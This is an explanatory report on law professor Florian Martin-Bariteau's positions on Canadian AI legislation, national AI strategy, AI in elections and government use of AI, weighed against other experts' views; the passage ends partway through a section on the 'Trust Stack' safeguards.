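# Florian Martin-Bariteau on AI governance and public policy in Canada

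## Who is Florian Martin-Bariteau, and which Canadian policies have they responded to?

Florian Martin-Bariteau is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who works on technology law and comments on AI policy in Canada and abroad. They and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, lead the Global Policy Briefs on AI, a series of short expert reports for governments. Martin-Bariteau has commented publicly on federal AI legislation since 2022, when the Canadian government first tried to write an AI law. Most of what they have responded to since then has been either a bill that Parliament never passed or a document with no legal force.

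### Career and current posts

Martin-Bariteau studied law at Aix-Marseille in France, then lectured in the law faculty and the computer science department at the Université de Montréal. They joined the University of Ottawa in September 2016 and received a doctorate from Montréal that December. Their first book, *Le droit de marque*, was on trademark law and grew out of their doctoral work. They had also worked as a developer and a publicist, according to the University of Ottawa's current faculty profile, *Florian Martin-Bariteau*.

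According to that profile, they are now a full professor in the Common Law Section, the University Research Chair in Technology and Society, and the director of the Centre for Law, Technology and Society. Several older pages still list them as an associate or assistant professor. The chair's first term ran from 2020 to 2025. The University of Ottawa has since renewed it with a new emphasis on algorithmic platforms and quantum technologies, according to the university's *At the frontiers of technology and society*.

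They also direct the AI + Society Initiative, a research programme on the ethical, legal and social effects of AI. It began around 2020 with a gift of $750,000 over four years from Scotiabank, one of Canada's large banks, according to 3BL Media's *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation*. The Initiative operates under the Centre, which Martin-Bariteau already directed. The gift funded postdoctoral fellowships on AI and inclusion and on AI and regulation. Scotiabank had an interest in the subject, since one of its executives said at the time that industry had an opportunity to work with regulators on governance standards. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the bank had a say over the findings. As of June 2026, the University of Ottawa still listed Martin-Bariteau as the Initiative's director.

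They were a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard University in 2022–2023 and are now a faculty associate there. Their fellowship project concerned legal protection for whistleblowers and for security researchers who work in the public interest to find flaws, on the theory that insiders and outsiders willing to disclose problems help a society check its AI systems. The University of Ottawa's *Dr. Florian Martin-Bariteau joins Harvard Berkman-Klein Center as Fellow* cites Edward Snowden and Frances Haugen among the project's examples.

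Their main scholarly contribution on AI is *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (LexisNexis Canada, 2021), a peer-reviewed, 422-page collection they edited with Teresa Scassa, an Ottawa colleague who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy. Its chapters examine how far existing rules cover AI and where they leave gaps, taking copyright, contract, tort, competition, administrative law and health law, among other fields, one at a time. Contributors include Régis and Michael Geist, an Ottawa law professor whose writing on Canadian digital bills is cited often below. The Scotiabank fund also supported the book, according to the University of Ottawa's announcement.

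### What they have said, and with whom

Martin-Bariteau often publishes with others, and some pages that feature them present a colleague's statements, so attributing views to them takes care. Their solo statements are mostly short. The Berkman Klein Center lists an August 2022 episode of Geist's *Law Bytes* podcast, in which they discussed the AI bill two months after its introduction, and a March 2024 *Policy Options* article on the Online Harms Act, a bill on harmful internet content that also died before passage. Their author page at *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper, lists a July 2023 opinion piece about weak transparency, oversight and accountability in AI development. Their most recent solo statement on federal strategy is a paragraph the university sent to journalists in June 2026.

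In April 2023, Martin-Bariteau and Maroussia Lévesque, another Berkman Klein affiliate, published an article on the AI bill with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its title, "AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government", summarizes its argument. Martin-Bariteau's advice to public bodies includes a 2022 report for the Council of Europe, on blockchain and human rights rather than AI.

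The two Global Policy Briefs are by far the fullest statements. IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium, publishes them jointly with the AI + Society Initiative. Both followed the same method. Régis and Martin-Bariteau pick a theme and invite a small group of experts from several countries. The group spends a week together in Rome, hosted by an Italian society for the study of international organisation. The resulting brief recommends four actions in language meant for officials.

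The first retreat, in December 2024, produced *AI in the Ballot Box*, on elections. It has seven authors, from universities in Canada, Colombia, the United Kingdom, Brazil and France. They released it in February 2025 and presented it on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and it is now available in nine languages, according to the University of Ottawa. The second retreat, in December 2025, led to *Governing with AI*, on the use of AI in public administration. It has eight authors, and IVADO launched it on 9 March 2026 (IVADO, 2026). Régis, Martin-Bariteau, Jake Okechukwu Effoduh of Toronto Metropolitan University and Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza of Rio de Janeiro worked on both.

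A week is a short time, and the format suits agreement among people invited for their knowledge of the field. The university's accounts of the two briefs mention no outside review or public call for evidence. They do say that the views are solely those of the authors, so neither IVADO nor the funders (including Quebec's public research fund, for the first brief) has endorsed the recommendations. Seven or eight people share responsibility for each brief's proposals. Martin-Bariteau signed the briefs and helped lead the process, but nobody outside the group can tell which parts Martin-Bariteau drafted.

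### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The first federal proposal they responded to was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, whose other two parts would have replaced the private-sector privacy law and set up a tribunal for privacy cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

AIDA would have applied to people who designed, developed, supplied or managed AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, but not to federal government institutions. Its main duties were for companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. They would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and notify the minister if it caused or was likely to cause material harm. The bill would also have created criminal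 offences for the worst conduct, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury.

The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. This definition easily covers an applicant who misses out on a job because of a faulty hiring system, but it is much harder to apply when large numbers of fabricated videos leave a whole electorate unsure what to believe, because no single voter can point to a loss. The bill defined biased output separately, using the grounds of discrimination in Canadian human rights law, which covered some group-based injustice without changing the definition of harm.

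The bill left the definition of "high-impact", and much of the detail on how companies should assess and mitigate risk, to regulations that the cabinet would write later. The government expected the drafting to take about two years after the bill passed. Members of Parliament were therefore voting on duties without knowing which systems those duties would cover. In late 2023, more than a year after the bill was introduced, François-Philippe Champagne, then the responsible minister, partly addressed the complaint by proposing amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing.

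Enforcement raised a separate problem. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), geographers at McGill University, trace the bill to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department charged with making Canadian industry more competitive. Its minister would have appointed the new AI and Data Commissioner and decided how much power the commissioner had. Brandusescu and Sieber consider promoting industry and regulating AI incompatible roles, and expect the department to favour promotion when the two conflict.

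By their account, the department held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it, and the AI provisions surprised Canadian AI researchers. Afterwards, it held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, nine of them with civil society. Many critics asked Parliament to split AIDA from the privacy provisions or drop it.

The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session and every bill still in progress. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AIDA's flaws delayed it so long that it died. The flaws explain why Bill C-27 was still in committee two and a half years after its introduction, but the prorogation had nothing to do with AI and would also have ended a well-drafted bill at the same stage.

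### From a voluntary code to AI for All

In September 2023, while AIDA was in committee, the government took a faster route and published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or sound. Signatories promised to work towards aims such as safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight, but there was no regulator or penalty to enforce those commitments. Scassa saw the timing as deliberate, because the code responded to worries about generative AI just as the parliamentary committee took up the bill. Scassa called both the code and the bill "industry-friendly" and noted that critics faulted both for a lack of public consultation. The comment appears in Rizk's *Canada's new AI measures*, a University of Ottawa notice for journalists. The notice lists Martin-Bariteau as an available expert but includes no statement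 from them, so the criticism should not be credited to both editors of the book.

After the April 2025 election, the new government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Solomon set up a task force and ran a month-long public consultation that October on a new national strategy, AI for All, which came out in June 2026. Earlier federal strategy had concentrated on research and innovation. The new strategy's themes include protecting Canadians and democracy, empowering citizens, and building "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computing capacity under Canadian control. Martin-Bariteau welcomed its breadth but found it light on policy proposals. A strategy creates no legal duties; those had to come from Parliament, where the government introduced two bills that same month.

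### Bills C-34 and C-36

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June 2026. It would place a legal duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, and perhaps on pornography sites. Each service would have to write a digital safety plan and satisfy a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, that the plan protects children. Penalties could reach 5% of a company's gross global revenue, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The chatbot provision is the important one for AI policy because it would put a binding safety duty on a class of AI product.

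The public argument has instead been mostly about a ban on social media accounts for people under 16. A platform with an approved safety plan could get an exemption, but the ban would start before the regulator could judge the plans. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, cites a Conservative MP's statement that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin issuing rules. In the meantime, millions of adults might have to prove their age to use services that the regulator would later exempt. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the regulator can judge the plans.

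The bill also delegates many key decisions, as AIDA did. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 left to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist, including the standard a platform must meet to earn its exemption. Geist is a determined critic of the bill, and some delegation is normal in a law about fast-changing products. One MP defended the delegation by saying that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Still, the 2023 "blank cheque" article objected to this way of legislating, and the government has kept to it.

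Second-reading debate on C-34 began on 21 October 2026. The bill then went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, testified on 1 December. By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and amendments were due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals lacked a majority when AIDA was before the House. They now have one, so the minister can largely decide which amendments pass.

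Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal private-sector privacy law, according to *Bill C-36* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and allow penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, rising to $25 million or 5% for certain offences. The bill contains no separate AI act, but Gowling WLG notes that it has provisions on automated decision-making, which would apply when companies use personal information to make decisions about people by machine. The government presents the bill as part of carrying out AI for All, but it would cover much less than AIDA because it would not apply to AI systems that handle no personal information.

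C-36 would also move enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to the commission that is to police online safety under C-34. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the law is not expected to take effect until about 2030.

Bill C-36 has moved more slowly than C-34. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading and not yet debated over the summer. On 19 September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, treated its outcome as a matter for the autumn session. In late October, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still listed privacy reform among the matters before Parliament. None of these sources places C-36 beyond second reading, and none dates from December or later.

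## What laws and national strategy do they want for AI?

Martin-Bariteau wants Canada to have an AI law separate from its privacy law, and wants federal departments to stop working on digital bills in isolation. With Maroussia Lévesque, they have also argued that the law itself should set out the main duties, rather than leave them to later regulations, and that an independent regulator should enforce it. Their comments don't specify which AI systems the law would cover or what companies would have to do. The most detailed rules Martin-Bariteau has endorsed are for elections, in a brief they wrote with six other experts.

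### Who should write and enforce the rules

Martin-Bariteau discussed AIDA with Geist in August 2022 on the Law Bytes episode *Florian Martin-Bariteau on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022). The show notes mention critics' concern about how much of the bill's substance would be left to future regulations, but do not make clear whether Martin-Bariteau shared it.

In an extract from their April 2023 article on the Berkman Klein Center's page *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (2023), Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau object that the minister would both write the detailed rules and enforce them, as "judge, jury and executioner". They argue that this should worry businesses as well as the public, because companies need a regulator that does not change course with each government, and Canadians need one with enough money, independence and expert staff to supervise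 the industry. According to a summary on the news site PYMNTS, they also argued that the bill's undefined terms left companies without legal certainty and that the later regulations would receive little democratic scrutiny.

This argument concerns who makes the rules, so it applies equally to a strict law and a lenient one. The usual defence of delegation is that AI changes faster than Parliament can amend a statute. The extract does not address that defence, but Parliament could compromise by setting the duties and naming the kinds of system they apply to, while leaving technical detail to regulations. The government's late-2023 amendments to AIDA moved towards this compromise.

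Three months later, Martin-Bariteau's solo article in The Hill Times turned from the bill to weak oversight of AI development and deployment themselves.

### From the Paris summit to AI for All

AIDA had failed to pass by February 2025, when world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. In The Canadian Press' *Trudeau in Paris ahead of global artificial intelligence summit* (2025), Martin-Bariteau said it was important "to remind people that Canada has something to say". They cited the 2017 Montreal declaration on responsible AI as evidence of Canadian leadership. They also argued that joint statements by heads of state have practical effects because countries tend to follow them up at home. They said that after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, for example, most signatories began building national capacity on AI safety.

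Canada's own record supports this in part. Summit statements have led to a new institute there more readily than to new law. Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, after leaders at that year's Seoul summit agreed to create a network of such bodies. The institute's job is research, not enforcement. In Paris, Canada signed the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It also signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Four months later, Solomon promised in his first speech as AI minister to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", as Global News reported. He said his regulatory work would focus on data protection and privacy.

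Martin-Bariteau welcomed Solomon's appointment in May 2025 as a sign that AI was now a priority. In an interview for The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for ‘cabinet co-ordination’ on digital files*, they said they had been pushing for a "whole of government" approach to digital policy. They complained that two departments under the previous government had written separate approaches to platforms' algorithms and content moderation. The online harms bill would have created a digital safety commission, and AIDA would have created its own regulator.

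The 2026 bills would fix some of this. C-34 and C-36 still belong to different ministers, but one commission would enforce both. The drawback is that the Privacy Commissioner, who is already independent, would lose privacy enforcement. A single regulator would address Martin-Bariteau's 2025 complaint about coordination. Whether it would also meet the 2023 demand for independence depends on how the government appoints and funds the commission.

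Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026. The government had received more than 11,000 submissions and the advice of a 28-member task force, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a page published by the industry department (ISED). In a statement in the University of Ottawa's notice to journalists, Martin-Bariteau welcomed the whole-of-government approach they had asked for in 2025. Their main reason for wanting regulation was that "Without trust there is no adoption", and that trust requires accountability and governance frameworks for AI systems and their developers. They concluded that the strategy, though light on policy proposals, sent a "clear signal" that regulation was part of Canada's new approach.

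Other specialists saw no such signal in the same document. The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) collected reactions within a day of the strategy's release. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, found the framework "largely voluntary". It relied on certification schemes, standards and talks with companies, and did not commit the government to binding rules for any type of high-risk system. Attard-Frost thought AIDA, for all its flaws, had at least set some clear requirements for companies and made them disclose information to the public. Lévesque said the strategy concentrated on privacy and children and left "people on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected".

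Martin-Bariteau's reading looked better within two weeks, after the government introduced two bills with binding duties. But Attard-Frost had expected both bills and still found the strategy inadequate, and neither bill sets general safety duties for high-risk AI. Martin-Bariteau also welcomed the strategy more warmly than their own argument supports. By their standard, trust depends on accountability frameworks for systems and developers, and the strategy contains too few of them to have earned much trust yet.

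### A separate bill for AI

Just before Solomon tabled Bill C-36, Martin-Bariteau called it "a wise decision" to leave an AI act out of the privacy bill, and said that AI governance is "broader than privacy" and deserves its own bill. They still hoped the privacy bill would include some provisions specific to AI. Logothetis quotes their comment in full in *Liberals to reintroduce privacy reform bill*, a University of Ottawa notice.

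Martin-Bariteau praised the government for omitting an AI act, then asked for one. These comments would be consistent if the objection is to combining AI and privacy in one bill, though Martin-Bariteau did not spell out this reasoning. Bill C-27 combined them, and when it failed, so did privacy reform. A separate AI bill would get its own committee hearings, and a dispute over it would not hold up the privacy law. Some AI questions are still privacy questions. When a bank uses a customer's personal information to refuse a loan automatically, privacy law is a sensible place to require an explanation. It is much less useful when software that controls a power grid fails, because the failure may not involve personal information.

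C-36 contains provisions on automated decisions, which is part of what they hoped for. The separate AI bill has not appeared, and Attard-Frost's reading of the strategy suggests that the government has no plan for one. If so, leaving AI out of C-36 was a decision to do without an AI act, and Martin-Bariteau did not mean to praise that.

The comment also leaves most of the design open, including when the separate bill should come, which minister should write it, who the regulator should be, and whether the bill should cover federal institutions, which AIDA exempted. A new regulator could recreate the overlap they criticised in 2025, while the planned commission would already have to oversee online safety and privacy. Lévesque's own proposals, which Martin-Bariteau may well agree with, are more specific. They include a law that would let people understand and contest decisions made by AI and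 would establish who is responsible at each point in the supply chain.

### Would more regulation hold back innovation?

The American Vice-President, JD Vance, made the opposing case in Paris, saying that "excessive" regulation would "kill a transformative sector", according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Harley Finkelstein, the president of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, shared the speech approvingly. Trudeau called for guardrails in Paris, but even he warned against "heavy-handed" rules.

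On 26 November 2025, Antoine Guilmain gave Canadian MPs a more careful version of the argument than Vance's slogan. Guilmain co-leads the cybersecurity and data protection group at the law firm Gowling WLG, but he told the House of Commons ethics committee that he was speaking only for himself. He warned against assuming that newer, faster or heavier rules are better (House of Commons, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025).

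He argued that new technology seldom needs new law. Copyright, liability and data protection rules already apply to AI, and Quebec already regulates automated decisions, so Parliament should look for gaps before adding duties. On how fast to legislate, he pointed to the European Union, where officials were proposing to delay parts of the AI Act and simplify smaller firms' obligations a little over a year after it came into force in August 2024. He also said that AIDA would have required several assessments over a system's life, which is rarely feasible for the organisations he advises, even if it sounds sensible. Such burdens fall hardest on small and medium-sized companies.

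The European example is his strongest evidence, because it shows a legislature reconsidering its own law almost immediately. His evidence on burdens is weaker because it comes from his practice, where his clients are the organisations that bear the costs. People harmed by a faulty system do not usually hire a corporate privacy lawyer, so he probably sees less of their side. He was also guessing when he told MPs that a survey on Quebec's privacy law would probably give surprising results, since nobody had cited such a survey.

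Guilmain is also closer to Martin-Bariteau than the contrast with Vance suggests. He counted at least 70 references to future regulations in the 20 pages of AIDA's last version, which supports the "blank cheque" complaint. He accepted that AI legislation could succeed if it was based on risk, assigned responsibility along the supply chain, matched international concepts and followed real consultation. He disagrees mainly with Martin-Bariteau's belief that AI needs its own statute.

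Martin-Bariteau answers the innovation argument by saying that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. Attard-Frost cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI and 75% expected the government to regulate it. These results show that many Canadians want regulation, but not that regulation would lead them to use AI more, and people often use products they distrust. Sheldon Fernandez, who used to run the AI company DarwinAI, told The Walrus that trust sometimes slows innovation, because his company had to accept that AI systems are opaque in order to put them to use. Only one of DarwinAI's dozen or so clients was Canadian, which he attributed to an extremely risk-averse business climate. Clear rules might reassure risk-averse businesses or give them another reason to wait.

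The two sides are also partly talking about different groups, since Vance was worried about companies that build AI and Martin-Bariteau's statement is about people and organisations deciding whether to use it. A rule could slow a developer down and still make a hospital more willing to buy its product. Whether Canada gains overall depends on the size of the two effects, which neither side has measured.

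A middle position is to make better use of existing law. Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, argue that after AIDA's collapse the priority should be coordinating the rules Canada already has. This would address Martin-Bariteau's complaint about competing departments and would not require a new statute. It would not help where no rule exists, as with elections.

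### Rules for AI in elections

In *AI in the Ballot Box*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues note that most electoral laws predate generative AI. Many do not define synthetic media, so authorities cannot easily tell what is illegal or who is liable. The paper proposes action by governments, political parties and electoral authorities, and by states working together.

They argue that governments should update their electoral rules to define the key terms, list prohibited uses and allocate liability. The rules should ban misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election, such as a fake recording that misrepresents a candidate. Parties would have to label the AI-generated images, audio and video they use. Platforms would have to label AI-generated political advertisements and remove harmful content. The rules should also cover chatbots that give voters wrong information about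 where or how to vote. Independent authorities with enough money and technical skill would enforce the rules, which is consistent with what Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau wanted in 2023.

Régis and colleagues recognise that new rules could endanger political speech. They say the rules should be proportionate to the risk they seek to prevent, so that they do not significantly restrict political communication, but they do not explain how to judge proportionality. Canadian courts have a test for laws that limit a Charter right such as free expression. The government must show that the law has an important purpose, that the limit serves this purpose, that it restricts the right no more than reasonably necessary, and that its benefits outweigh its harm.

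A ban on synthetic audio that gives voters the wrong polling date would probably pass, since it protects the vote and suppresses no opinion. A ban on AI images that portray a candidate "misleadingly" is harder to defend. It could catch the satire and exaggeration common in campaigns, while allowing the same distortion made with ordinary editing software. The brief leaves each jurisdiction to define "misleading", which is the hardest question. It also cites with approval a use of synthetic speech that a badly drafted ban could have stopped. In Pakistan's 2024 election, the party of Imran Khan, who was in jail, used AI to deliver audio messages to voters.

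Their Gabonese example raises the same difficulty. Near the end of the 2023 campaign, recordings appeared online, supposedly of two opposition figures discussing strategy and foreign support. The president accused the opposition of planning an uprising, and the opposition called the recordings an "infamous use of AI". The brief does not establish whether they were fake. An electoral authority would have had to decide that within days, and a mistake would have either suppressed genuine evidence or let a forgery circulate. If the government controlled that authority, the incumbent could use the ban against opponents.

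Romania's case is more dramatic because in December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Régis and colleagues attribute the annulment to Russian interference, citing Romania's Foreign Intelligence Service, which reported AI-generated posts and accounts as well as conventional propaganda. They also mention some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority, but say only that Russia "presumably" organised them with the help of AI. They don't estimate how many votes AI changed. The case shows that foreign interference can lead a court to annul an election result, but it is weak evidence that AI was decisive.

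They also want political parties to adopt codes of conduct for using AI. Without one, each party may feel forced to use AI more aggressively because its rivals might. Under the proposed code, parties would avoid misleading content, label significant uses of AI, train their staff, direct chatbot users to official election information and review their own conduct after the vote. Five Swiss parties made a narrower commitment in 2023, and European parties endorsed a code for the 2024 European Parliament elections. A code is quicker to adopt than a law and less threatening to free speech, but it has no penalties, and the party most tempted to break it has the least reason to sign. The proposal describes codes as a "starting point", which seems right.

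Electoral authorities would put an independent team, under judicial oversight, in charge of preventing and responding to AI disruptions. It would work between elections as well as during them, publish a response plan and run simulations with platforms and news organisations. The plan borrows from emergency planning for epidemics and cyberattacks, and it is probably the most practical of the proposals because much of it doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The team would include party representatives so that parties accept its protocols as fair, but this could also bring partisan arguments into a decision that has to be made within hours.

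The most ambitious proposal is for International AI Electoral Trustkeepers, a standing group of experts who would monitor high-risk elections, send rapid-response teams and help countries that lack the skills to defend themselves. The group could grow out of the United Nations' electoral assistance division or the network of AI safety institutes. States would also agree on ways to share evidence and prosecute offenders across borders. Small countries need such help because they cannot easily investigate a foreign operation alone. But a government that manipulates its own elections is unlikely to invite the Trustkeepers in, and the American and British refusals in Paris suggest that even a general agreement on AI would be hard to reach.

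When the brief came out, Martin-Bariteau said in a statement for the University of Ottawa that Canada and other democracies "remain vulnerable" without a global effort to align laws and build capacity.

Canadian officials had similar worries. In 2024 the Chief Electoral Officer recommended a clear label on all election communications, paid or unpaid, that AI had generated or altered. In February 2025 an internal note from the office of the Commissioner of Canada Elections rated AI a "high" risk to the coming federal election. Lin reports in *Réglementer la persuasion par l’IA*, a policy note written for the Quebec AI institute Mila after December 2025, that the label was still not legally required.

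Lin also points out that chatbots can change how people plan to vote, a problem that the 2025 brief largely misses. During the 2025 federal election, researchers had Canadians talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the main party leaders. After one conversation of six to ten minutes, one in 11 of those who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot switched their voting intention to Carney, and one in 13 of those who talked to the chatbot for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, switched to him. Conventional advertising usually shifts preferences by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Lin has published research in this field and wants new rules. The experiment measured intentions among people who had agreed to chat, while a real campaign would first have to get voters to start the conversation, though even a much smaller effect could decide a close riding.

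Federal law barely covers chatbots that try to persuade voters. Election advertising must state who authorised it, but online material generally counts as advertising only if someone pays to place it. A party can therefore put a persuasive chatbot on its own website without telling visitors it is a machine. If the party uses the chatbot during the campaign, it must report the cost as an election expense. The ban in *AI in the Ballot Box* would not apply to a chatbot that persuaded people with accurate claims, and the paper's labelling rule would not clearly apply either, because it covers images, audio and video. Lin proposes a year-round duty to disclose both the use of AI and the sponsor, so that voters would know who is trying to persuade them. The duty would not restrict what the chatbot can argue.

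## How do they think governments should use AI?

Martin-Bariteau wants governments to start using AI now, but in small projects and only after fixing the service it is meant to improve. Nearly all the detail comes from *Governing with AI*, the March 2026 brief they wrote with Régis and six others. Martin-Bariteau and Scassa gave federal ministers and officials shorter advice two years earlier.

### Advice to the Treasury Board

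The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that manages the federal public service. Its president, Anita Anand, held a roundtable on 27 May 2024 to gather ideas for the public service's first AI strategy, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Minister Anand hosts AI roundtable to inform the first-ever artificial intelligence strategy* (2024). Martin-Bariteau and Scassa were among ten guests from universities and the national AI institutes. The University of Ottawa jointly credits the two professors with raising the rules for how the government buys AI. It also credits them with calling for whistleblower protection in the public service and in industry, and for reform of data governance and the Privacy Act alongside the AI strategy.

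The Privacy Act covers personal information held by federal institutions and is separate from the private-sector law that Bill C-36 would replace. In *Wanted*, a report for The Logic on the roundtable, Reevely (2024) quotes Scassa calling the Act "an antique". The government's chief data officer, Stephen Burt, agreed.

The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, published in March 2025, covered about half of this list. In it, the government promised to update procurement rules to suit the pace of AI and to set up a Centre of Expertise that would, among other things, help departments get their data ready. On privacy, the government promised only to address "ambiguities" and did not commit to reforming the Act. The strategy does not mention whistleblowers. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the government consulted many other people between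 May and October 2024 and departments had asked for similar help.

Privacy reform started later, when the government launched a review of the Privacy Act on 2 April 2026, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Government of Canada launches review of the Privacy Act* (2026). The government proposes to recognise privacy as a fundamental right and to let programs share personal data when this directly benefits individuals or the public. Privacy impact assessments would become mandatory, according to Gowling WLG's *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*. The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, supported many of the proposals that August. But Martin-Bariteau and Scassa had wanted the reform to happen alongside the AI strategy. Departments have been adopting AI since the roundtable under a law that Parliament has not substantially updated since 1983.

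### Fix the service before automating it

In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues argue that AI mostly amplifies what an administration already does. Bureaucracies apply fixed rules so that everyone gets equal treatment, but over time officials can put the rules ahead of their purpose, and departments can stop sharing what they know. When a department writes those rules into software, it repeats the same mistakes faster and makes them harder to see. For example, an office that wrongly rejects one claim in ten by hand will still do so after automating the same rules, but a clerk will be less likely to notice.

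They therefore recommend redesigning the service first. A department should say whose problem it wants to solve, choose measures of success, and consider automation only once the process works. Front-line staff should help design the system, partly because they know the informal workarounds that get people served when the official procedure fails. The department should then try a small project, monitor its effects on service quality, workload and fairness, and expand or abandon it. In IVADO's announcement of the brief, *Governing with AI* (2026), Martin-Bariteau went further than the brief does, calling "bottom-up, problem-driven planning" the "only credible way" to transform an administration with AI.

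Federal policy starts with AI and then looks for problems it could solve. Under its "think AI" approach, the Government of Canada requires each department to identify three areas with business problems that AI has a high potential to solve. The government says in its strategy that it doesn't want to adopt AI at all costs. But a department that has to find three uses for AI will probably find them, even where shortening a form would help people more.

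Régis and colleagues argue for caution by citing statistics that more than 80% of AI projects fail, double the rate for other projects. The evidence for this figure is weaker than it looks. They took it from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* introduces the claim with "some estimates suggest" and cites a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. RAND had interviewed data scientists and engineers from industry and academia about why projects fail, and such interviews cannot produce a failure rate. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure*, the number came from other research that RAND cited, and was "as many as 80%". The brief omits the OECD's qualification, and none of these sources ties the estimate to government projects.

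The same OECD chapter has better evidence. Of nearly 1,500 public-sector AI projects in a European Commission database, 58% were still in planning, development or a pilot. A British parliamentary committee found few examples of successful large-scale adoption and no system for learning from pilots. These findings support the advice to monitor projects and build on what works, but they also suggest that most governments already start small and that expanding a successful pilot is harder.

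### Train staff and bargain with suppliers together

For their second action, Régis and colleagues want public servants to learn how to use an AI system, when it is likely to fail, and what to do when it does. They also propose a support team of technical, legal, policy and service-design specialists that would help departments choose tools, set common standards for data and documentation, run pilots, and step in when a system needs to be recalibrated or withdrawn.

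Canada's planned Centre of Expertise is close to this, though its listed tasks are advice, coordination and monitoring, with no power to withdraw a system. In its first-year update, the Government of Canada reported that the Treasury Board Secretariat was acting as the hub while it laid the groundwork for a more formal centre. More than 31,000 employees had registered for basic AI courses, but registering doesn't show that they can spot a bad risk score. The strategy put the vacancy rate for digital jobs at 30%.

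The third action responds to the power of the few companies, mostly American and Chinese, that supply AI. A government that depends on one of them may be unable to inspect a tool that helps decide who gets welfare. Régis and colleagues propose that governments buy AI together, as they have bought vaccines, to get terms that none could get alone, such as the right to audit a system, clear documentation and the ability to move their data elsewhere. They want no single supplier to be indispensable, but they do not want governments to build everything themselves, which would be slower and create new weak points.

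Canada does depend on outside vendors, but less heavily than this account implies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, a University of Toronto study, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the federal AI register and found that departments had built 43.3% in-house, while outside vendors had supplied 38.1%. Microsoft was the largest vendor, with 46 systems, about one in nine of the total. These figures probably understate reliance on vendors, because the register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, and a department's own tool may still run on a company's model or cloud.

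Joint procurement would be hard to organise. Benefits software has to fit each country's laws, languages and records, whereas countries buying a vaccine want much the same product. The federal strategy also favours Canadian suppliers where possible, and partner governments may want to favour their own. The Government of Canada found that "rigid procurement processes" had already slowed some of its own projects. The brief gives no example of governments buying AI together. Governments could instead agree on standard contract clauses and then buy separately. That fits the brief's call to share licensing templates, but it gives up some of the bargaining power, because a vendor can more easily refuse a single customer than a group.

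### The Trust Stack

The fourth action is the Trust Stack, three layers of safeguards that Régis and colleagues want governments to anchor in administrative law, procurement rules and new AI regulation.

The information layer lets people know that a government is using AI and how. It includes a public AI register, clear labels on services that use AI, and an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of any AI tool's likely effects before a public body deploys it. The assessment results would be public.

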